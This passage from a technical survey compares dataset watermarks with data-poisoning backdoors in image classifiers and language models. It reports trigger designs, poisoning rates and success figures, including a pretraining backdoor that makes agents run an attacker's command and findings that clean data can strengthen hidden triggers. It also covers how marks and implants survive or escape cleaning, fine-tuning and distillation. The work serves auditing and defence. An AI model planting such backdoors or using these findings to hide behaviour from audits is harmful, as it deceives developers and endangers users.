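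The repetitions apparently used new test images rather than newly trained models, so the 100% is not a detection rate over many marked models. The p-value also means something different from the one in Alice's test. Her key was random, so she could calculate how often a clean model would match it. Here the randomness comes from the choice of test images, and a low p-value shows only that this model responds to this trigger by more than the margin. The owner has to assume that clean models don't respond this strongly. That is plausible for a white square and a margin of 0.5, but Li and colleagues reported no tests on clean models.

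### Keeping the labels correct

Wrong labels are easy to notice, but a trigger on correctly labelled images usually has little effect, because the model can classify the images by their ordinary features and ignore the trigger. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, solved this by first altering the examples slightly so that their ordinary features became misleading. The model then learned to rely on the trigger as the most useful clue to the label.

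They marked only examples from the target class, so their percentages are shares of that class, not of the whole dataset. The table gives both. The last column shows how often the test flagged a marked model over 100 repetitions, each with 200 new test examples and a margin of 0.1.

| Dataset and trigger | Share of target class marked | Share of all data | Trigger success | Tests that detected the mark |
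|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, an inserted word | 1% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Spoken digits, a short pulse | 1% | 0.1% | 88.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, a coloured patch | 1% | 0.1% | 46.9% | 97.6% |
| TinyImageNet, a coloured patch | 1% | 0.005% | 11.8% | 0% |
| | 5% | 0.025% | 28.6% | 56.5% |
| | 10% | 0.05% | 52.2% | 100% |

The film reviews needed only about 125 marked examples, and the last row corresponds to about 50 images. The failure in the fourth row is probably due more to the test than to the mark. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so a clean model would rarely put a picture in the target class by mistake. A success rate of 11.8% is therefore a clear trace, but it barely exceeds the margin. With a smaller margin, the test might have detected the mark, but it might also have flagged clean models. Tang and colleagues found no false positives with the margin at 0.1, though they don't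 say how many clean models they tested.

The owner uses her own model to alter the examples, and altered images work less well on other architectures. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the target class marked, the test always detected the mark in a ResNet, the architecture she had used. It succeeded 65.5% of the time on a VGG network and 58% on an Inception network. When she made text marks with the language model BERT, the test always detected them in two closely related models.

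A marked example can look odd even when its label is correct. In one example, a sentence about actors reading the phone book ends with the stray word "focusing", which is the trigger. Another version uses a verb tense as the trigger, as in "Some actors will have been having so much charisma". A careful reader would notice that both sentences are odd, but might not guess that they were part of a watermark. Two automatic filters for unusual images found no more than 3.4% of the marked pictures.

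### Errors without a chosen target

Anyone who discovers the trigger of an ordinary backdoor watermark can make the model give the owner's chosen answer. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) tries to reduce this danger by making the trigger cause scattered errors. One version gives the triggered images random labels. The other keeps the labels correct and alters each image differently, with the alterations chosen to leave the trained model uncertain.

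They marked 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and in a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The trigger caused errors on 74% to 92% of test images. On CIFAR-10, the version with random labels caused the model's predictions to spread almost evenly over the ten classes.

There is no target class, so the owner measures how much the trigger lowers the probability of the correct class. The margin was 0.25. The table shows the average drop, with the p-value in brackets.

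| Model and trigger | CIFAR-10, random labels | CIFAR-10, correct labels | ImageNet subset, random labels | ImageNet subset, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model, right trigger | 0.76 (10<sup>-36</sup>) | 0.61 (10<sup>-14</sup>) | 0.80 (10<sup>-10</sup>) | 0.48 (0.003) |
| Marked model, wrong trigger | −0.03 (1.00) | 0.19 (0.97) | 0.13 (0.97) | 0.06 (1.00) |
| Clean model, right trigger | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.02 (1.00) | 0.02 (1.00) | 0.14 (0.96) |

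The test gave the right answer every time, but each entry describes a single case, so the table can't establish a detection rate or a false positive rate. In the bottom right entry, the altered images lowered even a clean model's confidence by 0.14, since almost any disturbance can make a classifier less sure of the correct answer. This makes the effect of an untargeted mark less distinctive than a rise in one particular wrong answer.

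Li and colleagues call their mark harmless because nobody can use it to choose the model's answer. But somebody who knows the trigger can still make the model fail. The mark also reduced accuracy on ordinary images in the ImageNet subset, from 67.3% to 62.6% with random labels and to 59.6% with correct ones. Zhu and colleagues, who designed HoneyImage, object to backdoor watermarks in general because such marks work by causing errors, which can hurt people who use the dataset with permission.

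### A secret that the training text never contains

The triggers described so far are present in the marked data, so a thorough inspection could find them. The secret prompts of Bouaziz and colleagues avoid this because, as with Alice's noise images, the owner keeps the secret pair out of her dataset. Instead, she uses her own language model to find passages that would change a model's weights much as the pair would, and adds those. The search is harder than for images because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the method works with blends of words and turns them back into text at the end.

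Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens that included these passages. To test a model, the owner sends the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so a clean model has a 20 in 49,000 chance, or 0.04%, of matching any one secret token. With four secrets of five tokens each, matching 17 of the 20 secret tokens gives a p-value of about 10<sup>-55</sup>, the level reported for the largest model.

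This p-value is as well founded as Alice's, because the owner drew the responses at random. A token counts as a match even if the model ranks it twentieth, so a significant result doesn't mean that the model would recite the secret. The test therefore needs the model's 20 most likely tokens as well as its generated text, though some commercial services show these to users.

Larger models learned the secrets better, and passages made with a larger model worked better on a smaller model than passages made with a model of its own size. When the tested model had 135 million parameters, the p-value was about 10<sup>-3</sup> for passages made with a model of the same size and 10<sup>-11</sup> for those made with the largest model. The owner also needs to know which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the trainer will use. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether the passages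 work with a different one.

Someone inspecting only the data could easily flag these documents as suspicious, because the passages are gibberish and a standard text-quality filter rejected all of them. But reading the documents wouldn't reveal what they would teach a model. Searching for the secret pair wouldn't either, because no document contains the complete key.

In the printed example, the planted passages repeat fragments of the secret sequence (the prompt followed by the response), such as "fulfil" and "Hop Walter", though never the whole sequence. An inspector might notice the repetition, but would still have to guess the rest of the sequence and the order of its tokens.

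The idea also doesn't depend on gibberish. The earlier image version uses real pictures with small alterations and correct labels, so a filter for nonsense wouldn't catch them. If somebody found a way to write fluent passages with the same effect, finding nothing suspicious in the text would be weak evidence that the model had no hidden behaviour. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that further work could make the passages harder to spot and that others could use the method to plant harmful behaviour.

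### Backdoors in models trained without labels

All the image watermarks above depend on labels, but contrastive learning, a common way to train image models, doesn't use them. It trains a model, called an encoder, to produce similar features for two random crops of the same picture. Developers later add a small classifier for their own task. An owner who wants to mark an unlabeled dataset can't tie a trigger to a label, and usually doesn't know what the later task will be.

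Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, tested whether six published attacks on contrastive learning could serve as watermarks. They poisoned 1% of the data and trained encoders with four contrastive methods. The table shows how often the trigger led to the target class. Chance is about 10% on CIFAR-10. ImageNet100 contains larger images in 100 classes.

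| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNet100 | Use as a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder | Chance | Not tested | Unsuitable |
| CorruptEncoder | Chance | Not tested | Unsuitable |
| SSL-Backdoor | 13–39% | Near chance | Small images only |
| CTRL | 10–98% | Near chance | Small images only, and not with every training method |
| BLTO | 91–93% | About 10 points lower | Works on both |
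| Noisy Alignment | 88–100% | About 85–100% | Works on both, but the alteration is obvious |

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed because they were designed for an attacker who knows the later task and whose target class doesn't appear in the original training data. Dai and colleagues chose trucks as the target, but CIFAR-10 already contains thousands of ordinary pictures of trucks, which, according to their analysis, prevented the encoder from linking the trigger to the class. An attacker targeting a particular victim may be able to meet both conditions, but the owner of a public dataset generally can't.

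SSL-Backdoor and CTRL failed on larger images because their triggers don't grow with the image. A patch that covers much of an image 32 pixels wide covers very little of one 224 pixels wide. Dai and colleagues give a similar explanation for CTRL, which spreads a faint fixed pattern over the image.

The owner's test doesn't require the trigger to produce the target class. She sends the model pictures from many classes and computes the average cosine similarity between its outputs, first without the trigger (*S*) and then with it (*S*′). A backdoor pulls triggered pictures towards the same place, so the difference

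$$\Delta=S'-S$$

should be larger for a marked model. This made even SSL-Backdoor useful on CIFAR-10, although the attack itself had mostly failed. On one of the four training methods, its trigger reached the target class only 13% of the time, but Δ was 0.054, against 0.022 to 0.024 for the three clean encoders trained the same way.

The best results required access to the encoder's features or the classifier's probabilities. With predicted labels alone, the test hardly worked on ImageNet100 for any of the attacks. Noisy Alignment gave the strongest signal, but it joins pictures together, which anyone who looked at the data would notice. On a standard visual similarity scale, where 1 means identical, its altered CIFAR-10 pictures scored 0.12, compared with 0.95 for BLTO.

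Each published rate was computed from four marked and twelve clean encoders, and some of the clean ones scored nearly as high as the marked ones. A strong attack therefore doesn't automatically make a reliable watermark. An attacker needs the trigger to work on one victim's model, but a data owner needs it to work on any model a stranger trains on the data and to have no effect on models trained without that data.

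### Declaring that data is poisoned

In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu and colleagues propose a second watermark that lets authorised users identify poisoned images. In their example, a company publishes dashcam pictures that it has altered so that models can't learn from them. Approved researchers receive a key to check the pictures, then remove the poison with the company's software. Other users don't receive the key and can't train models on the pictures.

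This watermark is for testing data, not models. The key ζ is a list of numbers, one for each colour value in the image *x*. An authorised user multiplies each colour value by its number in ζ, adds up the products, and concludes that the image is poisoned if the total, ζ<sup>⊤</sup>*x*, exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the key consists of random plus and minus ones. In an image with *d* colour values, the total for a clean picture then varies by roughly √*d*. A watermark that shifts *q* of those values by ε in the direction of the key adds *q*ε. The watermark stands out when *q*ε is larger than √*d*, or

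$$q>\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

This applies when a third party adds the watermark after the poisoning. If the poisoner adds both, they can reserve *q* colour values for the watermark and restrict the key to those values. The total for a clean picture then varies only by about √*q*, so *q* needs to exceed only 1/ε². For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, and the limit ε used in the backdoor experiments, the threshold is about 880 when a third party adds the watermark and about 250 when the poisoner does, ignoring constant factors.

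Reserving values for the watermark leaves fewer for the poison. The table shows this for Narcissus, a backdoor attack that keeps labels correct. The AUC measures how well the key separates poisoned images from clean ones.

| Colour values marked | AUC, mark added afterwards | Backdoor success | AUC, mark and poison made together | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 93% | 0.93 | 91% |
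| 500 | 0.95 | 93% | 0.997 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 92% | 0.999 | 92% |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 | 22% |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 | 10% |

A dataset can therefore carry a working backdoor and a nearly perfect warning about it. The warning depends on the poisoner being honest and on keeping the key from unauthorised users. Zhu and colleagues suggest changing the key every month and adding a separate authentication code to prevent forgeries. These measures don't help an auditor much, since an attacker has no reason to declare a malicious implant, and data without a declaration may still be poisoned.

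### Which mark is most like an attack

The most important properties to compare are how strongly the model reacts to the trigger, how rare the trigger is, and how much data the implant needs. The last row shows the malicious backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in agents.

| Implant | Data altered | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 5% of images, with wrong labels | White square or black line | Target class for 74–99.5% of images |
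| Tang and colleagues, film reviews | 0.5% of reviews, with correct labels | A word or a verb tense | Target class for 91–99.9% of reviews |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | 10% of images | A square, or a different pattern in each image | Scattered errors on 74–92% of images |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Under 0.005% of tokens | 256 random tokens | Secret tokens rank among the likeliest |
| Hu and colleagues (attack) | 0.1% of the pretraining text | Everyday wording or a rare string | Attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, for 92.7% or 10.5% of requests |

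The mark in film reviews is probably the closest match overall. It needs only about 125 examples, half the number of documents Souly and colleagues used to plant their backdoor. The examples' labels look normal, and the mark almost completely controls the model's answer. The main limitation of the comparison is that the model is a small classifier that only decides whether a review is positive or negative. Learning to switch between two answers is much simpler than learning to write a harmful command.

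The secret prompts are closer to an attack on a large language model in how they enter the pretraining data and how little of it they need. But their effect is far weaker, so they don't show that the same amount of indirect poisoning could plant a dangerous behaviour.

The cases differ most in how rare the trigger is. An auditor might try white squares, or use one of the scanners that search for unknown triggers, although many of these are designed for a trigger that is the same in every image. Nobody could try every possible secret prompt, because there are about 10<sup>1200</sup> sequences of 256 tokens. But attackers who can't type the trigger into the victim's system themselves need a less rare one that ordinary users or documents will supply, and an auditor is more likely to come across that kind by accident.

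## What removes a mark and what does not

After an owner or an attacker alters a dataset, other people clean it, mix it with other data, train on it and often fine-tune the resulting model. Each step can weaken an implant by accident, and a trainer who suspects an implant can try to remove it. Results on accidental loss help an auditor judge whether an implant would survive ordinary development, and results on deliberate removal help show whether a developer could make a model safe without finding the implant.

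### Cleaning the data

An ordinary filter can remove a conspicuous mark, such as the gibberish passages that carried Bouaziz and colleagues' secret prompts. Fluent marks are harder to filter out, but edits to the text can still damage them.

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* tested three kinds of edit on marked benchmark questions: deleting random words, replacing words with synonyms and inserting emoji. The editing rate was 20% for two benchmarks and 30% for the third. The table gives the p-values after fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the edited questions, averaged over five edited versions.

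| Benchmark and rate | Test | No edits | Words deleted | Synonyms | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 20% | Word pairs | 0.00002 | 0.008 | 0.0007 | 0.030 |
| | Green list, reading mode | 0.000000008 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| | STAMP | 0.044 | 0.138 | 0.093 | 0.075 |
| ARC-Challenge, 20% | Word pairs | 0.0000006 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| | Green list, reading mode | 0.00000001 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
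| | STAMP | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| ARC-Easy, 30% | Word pairs | 0.000005 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| | Green list, reading mode | 0.000000005 | 0.059 | 0.0008 | 0.019 |
| | STAMP | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.023 |

The p-value for the word pairs stayed below 0.05 in all nine edited cases, compared with seven for the green list and five for STAMP. The green list lost the most evidence, probably because it depends on adjacent words. With a window of two words, deleting a fifth of the words at random leaves about half of the three-word combinations intact (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A word pair survives if both words remain anywhere in the question, which happens 64% of the time (0.8²).

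These edits are harsher than most routine cleaning, which would rarely delete a fifth of the words in a training text. The word-pair method is not claimed to survive a complete rewrite, because earlier work had shown that unrestricted rewriting can erase any statistical watermark.

*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) presents an image-cleaning method that applies to both marks and attacks and doesn't require knowing what was planted. The method starts from a reference set with few or no altered images, then makes small changes to all the other images until their features, as a group, resemble those of the reference set. Huang and colleagues tested it on radioactive marks and on two kinds of poisoning that leave labels correct: a backdoor, and a targeted attack that makes the model misclassify one chosen image.

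| Implant | Reference set | Effect before cleaning | Effect after cleaning | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in 1% of CIFAR-10 | 10% of the clean images | Works on 89.5% of images | 2.8% | 91.9%, 91.3% |
| | 30% of the clean images, plus poison | 89.5% | 31.9% | 91.9%, 91.9% |
| Targeted attack in 1% of CIFAR-10 | 10% of the clean images | Succeeds in 17 of 20 models | 0 of 20 | 92.0%, 91.4% |
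| | 30% of the clean images, plus poison | 17 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 92.0%, 92.0% |
| Radioactive marks in 10% of CIFAR-100 | 10% of the clean images | Detected in 20 of 20 models | 4 of 20 | 71.0%, 67.6% |
| | 30% of the clean images, plus marked ones | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 71.0%, 68.9% |

Using a clean reference set removed the backdoor almost entirely but left some trace of the marks, since the test would flag four or more of 20 clean models only 1.6% of the time. Removing the marks also lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the backdoor. The comparison is rough because the marks were in a different dataset and in ten times as large a share of the images.

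The method depends heavily on the reference set. In the rows with contaminated reference sets, the share of altered images was almost as large as in the full data, and the backdoor still worked on about a third of images. An existing automatic filter produced a better reference set by selecting the 3,000 cleanest-looking images in each class. With that set, backdoor success fell to 5.0% and accuracy to 89.6%. Training on the small clean reference set alone, without repairing the other images, also removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell to 56%.

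### Mixing in other data

Adding clean data does not reliably remove an implant. The word pairs faded as their share of the training data shrank, but dilution hardly affected Souly and colleagues' backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make an implant stronger.

In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these examples, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean examples, which were number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training doesn't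 explain the change, because training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone still produced no German.

The same thing happened with other implants.

| Implanted behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering like someone from the 19th century, learned from outdated bird names | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
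| Harmful or hostile answers, learned from examples of cheating on tasks | An instruction to do whatever passes the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the digit experiment, the poisoned images showed only the digits 0 to 4. The classifier learned to misread those digits with or without clean data, but the clean data made the trigger work on the unpoisoned digits too.

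Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the data don't reveal which of the two goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They express this in a simple regression model. With *n<sub>p</sub>* poisoned and *n<sub>c</sub>* clean examples, the strength of the behaviour when the trigger appears is

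$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}},$$

where *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and *a* is much smaller than *c*.

With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as illustrative values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. Adding unrelated examples (*q* = 0) instead leaves *L* at 0.03.

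The experiments broadly agree. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Replacing only half weakened the effect, while removing the names from every example eliminated it. About 500 poisoned examples were necessary even with 100,000 clean ones, and extreme dilution weakened the implant again. The regression model doesn't explain why the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

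These results come from fine-tuning two small language models, mostly with adapters, and from one small image classifier. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining. Still, the results give reason for caution about checking suspicious data by training a model on that data alone and looking for bad behaviour. Such a check could have cleared the German examples before they were added to a larger dataset that made them take effect.

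The clean examples in the German experiment never mentioned Michael, so unlike the unmarked text that diluted the word pairs, they didn't contradict the implant.

### Changing the training

Radioactive marks survived changes of architecture, and green-list watermarks survived adapter-only training. However, Sablayrolles and colleagues claim only that radioactive marks resist "blind" changes, made by a trainer who isn't looking for them. They expect that someone who analysed the model's features could find the marked direction.

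The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, can matter more. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the AdamW optimiser with plain gradient descent, Gemma 3 never learned to answer Michael in German. In the bird-name experiment, Qwen3-8B still learned the 19th-century manner with plain gradient descent, but the manner no longer depended on the name, so it became a general behaviour instead of a hidden one. The two experiments used different models, which may partly explain the different results.

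Huang and colleagues also tested four published defences that alter the training procedure, using the CIFAR-10 backdoor that worked on 89.5% of images. Three reduced its success to between 13% and 18%, but the model's accuracy fell from 91.9% to between 79% and 88%. The fourth, CBD, kept accuracy at 92.8%, but the backdoor still worked on 86.7% of images. CBD's developers had shown that it worked well against backdoors that use wrongly labelled images, whereas this backdoor used correctly labelled ones.

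### Further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again for a new purpose. Sander and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on data of which 10% carried a green-list watermark, then fine-tuned it again on conversations written by people. The p-value rose from about 10<sup>-15</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup>. Zhang and colleagues gave a model marked with TRACE a much longer second round of training, on 2.94 million unmarked examples. The p-value rose from about 10<sup>-94</sup> to 10<sup>-36</sup>.

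Such changes look enormous because p-values shrink very fast as a signal grows. Converted to standard errors on a normal curve, the signal that Sander and colleagues measured fell about 30%, from about 7.9 to 5.6. The TRACE signal fell about 40%, from about 20.6 to 12.5, and both marks remained easy to detect.

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary further training with deliberate removal of a mark. The mark is in the scores a model receives during training, not in any text. The model writes its own answers, and an evaluator returns only a score out of 100 for each. The evaluator secretly adds or subtracts up to five points depending on which of two acceptable styles an answer uses, such as ending a solution with "Therefore" or "So". The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often marked models followed the secret preferences than unmarked models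 did.

| Model and preference | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After training on unmarked scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, closing word, GSM8K | 43.6 | 39.2 | 43.4 |
| The same model, SVAMP | 64.9 | 58.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters, four problem-solving strategies | 15.4 | 15.2 | 18.7 |

Neither kind of further training removed the mark after 1,024 steps. The problem-solving strategies persisted better than the closing word, perhaps because ordinary instruction data seldom affects how a model plans a solution.

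Li and colleagues then tried to remove the mark from the larger model with 2,048 steps of training. Fine-tuning on a balanced mixture of tasks that involved the four strategies reduced the effect from 15.4 points to 7.2. Rewarding the opposite preferences reduced it to 1.8. Both methods required knowing which strategies carried the mark, and the second also required knowing which alternatives the evaluator had favoured, information that an auditor facing an unknown implant does not have.

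### Training a second model on the first one's outputs

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another's output probabilities. Developers use it to make smaller or cheaper models, so they may distill a marked model without trying to remove the mark. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on radioactive ImageNet images, distilled it, and ran the weight test on the copy. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the p-value.

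| Model tested | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the marked images | −4.9 | −12.6 | −48.8 | below −150 | – |
| Distilled copy | −1.6 | −3.1 | −13.6 | −34.2 | −137.4 |

With 2% or more of the images marked, the copy's p-value was below 0.001. With 1% marked, it was 0.026, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold but is weak evidence.

Tekgul and Asokan considered a trainer who copies their own marked model to remove the mark. They used model extraction, which trains the copy on the original's outputs for a large set of queries, in this case 100,000 ImageNet images unrelated to the original task. The weight-test columns again give logarithms, and a positive loss gap counts as detection.

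| Dataset | Share marked | Accuracy of original and copy | Original weight test | Loss gap | Improved weight test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 5,000 images each | 10% | 86.8%, 82.4% | −1.5 | 0.160 | −4.0 |
| | 20% | 86.0%, 80.3% | −2.3 | 0.240 | −3.3 |
| 10 classes, 500 images each | 10% | 87.0%, 85.7% | −0.2 | 0.034 | −0.6 |
| | 20% | 86.0%, 86.1% | −0.1 | 0.062 | −1.0 |
| 30 classes, 500 images each | 10% | 76.5%, 75.4% | −0.3 | 0.002 | −1.5 |
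| | 20% | 73.4%, 72.0% | −0.9 | 0.071 | −1.5 |
| 50 classes, 500 images each | 10% | 65.6%, 59.2% | −1.2 | −0.020 | −1.8 |
| | 20% | 65.8%, 63.9% | −3.3 | 0.143 | −3.8 |
| 100 classes, 500 images each | 10% | 61.6%, 54.8% | −2.6 | −0.033 | −8.3 |
| | 20% | 60.8%, 53.9% | −4.4 | 0.198 | −19.3 |

The improved weight test detected the mark in eight of the ten copies. It failed only on the smallest dataset, where it had also failed on the original models. The evidence was much weaker than before copying, when the logarithm had been −72.1 with 100 classes and 10% marked.

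The loss test failed on two copies, whose accuracy had dropped by about 6 and 7 points. Tekgul and Asokan conclude that copying preserves the mark unless it greatly reduces accuracy. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because another copy's accuracy fell by almost 7 points and it still had a loss gap of 0.198.

The German implant also passed from one model to another when the second was trained on number lists the first had generated. A search for German words would not have caught those lists. Training a new model on an old one's outputs is therefore not a reliable way to remove hidden behaviour.

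### Why removal cuts both ways

A malicious implant usually goes through the same routine processing as a mark, because the developer doesn't know about either. Many marks survived that processing, so a developer can't assume it would destroy a backdoor. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived later training on clean data, and other backdoors have survived safety training. But a mark's survival doesn't prove that a backdoor would keep working. An owner who loses 40% of a strong signal still has overwhelming evidence, while a backdoor weakened that much might often fail.

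Deliberate removal is a greater threat to marks. In *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) defeated all eleven dataset-verification methods they tested. An owner therefore has a better chance of catching a careless trainer than a determined one, and a test that finds no mark doesn't clear a trainer who had reason to hide that they used the data.

Defenders might use similar methods against malicious implants. Huang and colleagues present their image-cleaning method as both a defence against poisoning and an attack on data tracing. A developer who cleans data for safety may therefore also erase honest owners' marks, and a dishonest developer could cite safety as a reason for erasing them.

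A process that removes a known mark may leave a different implant in place. The defence CBD, for example, worked on backdoors with wrong labels but failed on one with correct labels. Rewarding the opposite of one secret preference creates no training pressure to remove an unrelated backdoor. A test may also miss a known mark that is still there, as the original weight test did in Tekgul and Asokan's copies with 30 classes.

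## False alarms, and what changes when the key is unknown

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a test that flags every model catches every marked one. An owner who drew her key at random can calculate the false positive rate. An auditor has no key, so they have to estimate it from clean models, and it grows with every candidate implant they try.

### Why a random key gives an exact rate

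Measuring a false positive rate directly requires retraining the suspect model many times without the owner's data and counting how often the test flags it. Nobody can do this for a large commercial model. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the random numbers in news articles, explain why an owner can't instead compare the model's loss on her article with its loss on many articles it never trained on. Suppose the loss on every comparison article is 1, but models trained without her article have a loss on it of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance events in training. If she treats any loss below 0.5 as proof, she will accuse half of all clean models, yet the comparison articles will suggest a false positive rate of zero. She needs to know how the loss on her article varies between models, and the comparison only measures how one model's loss varies between articles.

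A random key avoids the problem, which is why the false positive rate for the nine-digit numbers is at most *k*/*N*. In any clean model, at most *k* of the *N* possible numbers can be among the *k* with the lowest loss, so the owner doesn't need to know how clean models differ.

The argument holds only if the draw is uniform and its result has no connection with the clean model. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using a meaningless string that people are unlikely to read, such as one hidden in a web page's code. If other websites repeated the string, a model could learn it without training on the owner's pages.

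The word-pair test in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* applies the same reasoning to a count. The candidate words rank between about 50th and 500th by the number of examples that contain them, which gives roughly 100,000 possible pairs. The owner's key is *d* = 250 of these *N* pairs. Suppose that *K* of all the pairs pass her threshold in the suspect model's text, including *x* from her key. If the text has no connection with the key, her draw is like taking *d* balls from an urn of *N* balls, *K* of which are red. The p-value is the chance of drawing at least *x* red ones, which follows the hypergeometric distribution:

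$$p=\sum_{z\ge x}\frac{\binom{K}{z}\binom{N-K}{d-z}}{\binom{N}{d}} .$$

Suppose a key consists of three pairs chosen from ten candidates, which gives 120 possible keys. If four pairs pass, four of those keys consist entirely of passing pairs. An owner whose three secret pairs all pass therefore has a p-value of 4/120, or 0.033.

The study's theorem states that, for any fixed collection of generated text and any threshold α between 0 and 1,

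$$\Pr_{\text{key}}\,[\,p\le\alpha\,]\le\alpha .$$

The probability is taken over the draw of the key, so the result holds for any architecture, training procedure or sampling method. It also doesn't require the pairs to be independent, and they aren't, because many share a word. The owner can choose the correlation threshold after seeing the text, as long as she doesn't use the key to choose it.

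To check the theorem, the study drew 1,000 random keys for each of two unmarked models. At each threshold, the share of keys that produced a false positive was close to the nominal rate and generally below it. Because the randomness is in the key, one clean model is enough to try a thousand keys, whereas checking a test without a random key requires many clean models.

### Two tests that flagged clean models

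STAMP, the method that compares a public rewording with private ones, also uses random keys, but its p-value comes from a t-test on the differences in perplexity, which treats the questions, not the keys, as the random sample. A single public key may have influenced the wording of every question. If the words that key favours happen to be easy for the model to predict, the whole public version will have a lower perplexity, and adding questions will make this accidental difference more statistically significant.

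The word-pair study measured the effect by drawing 1,000 sets of keys and testing clean models with each. The average difference in perplexity was close to zero, as expected for clean models, but individual draws were often far from zero. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on MMLU questions with four private versions, the average was 0.1 and the standard deviation was 6.9. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate on MMLU reached 15.8%.

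That figure leaves out a step in the design by Rastogi and colleagues, who clip the top 5% of outliers before the t-test so that a few extreme questions don't dominate the result. On clean models, clipping moved the average difference to between −0.37 and −0.73, and a negative difference counts as evidence of training. With clipping, the false positive rate exceeded the nominal rate for every model and dataset in the check.

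Rastogi and colleagues had looked for false positives and found none. Their main check gave 12 p-values, the lowest being 0.07. But even if the true false-positive rate were 15.8%, 12 independent tests would produce no false positives about 13% of the time. These tests weren't fully independent, because half of them reused the public keys from the other half.

An exact test could use the owner's random choice of which version to publish. If there are five versions of the whole dataset, a clean model has a one in five chance of ranking the published one first, so the p-value can't go below 0.2. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 private versions. Drawing the public version separately for each question would be more practical, because it gives as many random draws as there are questions. Rastogi and colleagues' design already allows each document to have its own keys.

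The other failure involves no random key. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, turned CTRL into a watermark for CIFAR-10. CTRL is one of the attacks that Dai and colleagues later evaluated, and the owner's test resembles theirs. She checks whether the trigger makes the encoder's features for different pictures significantly more alike. The test detected all six encoders trained on the marked data. The table shows the test's p-values for encoders trained on three other image collections.

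| Training method and network | SVHN | ImageNette | ImageWoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, VGG16 | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 10<sup>-49</sup> |
| SimCLR, ResNet18 | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| BYOL, VGG16 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| BYOL, ResNet18 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| SimSiam, VGG16 | 0.17 | 10<sup>-8</sup> | 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| SimSiam, ResNet18 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Nine of these 18 p-values are below 0.05, though none of the encoders had trained on the marked data. This is probably because adding the same pattern to many pictures makes them more alike, and some encoders' features reflect that similarity even without training on the pattern. The p-value of 10<sup>-49</sup> is probably correct as evidence that the features were more alike, but it isn't evidence that training on the marked data was the cause.

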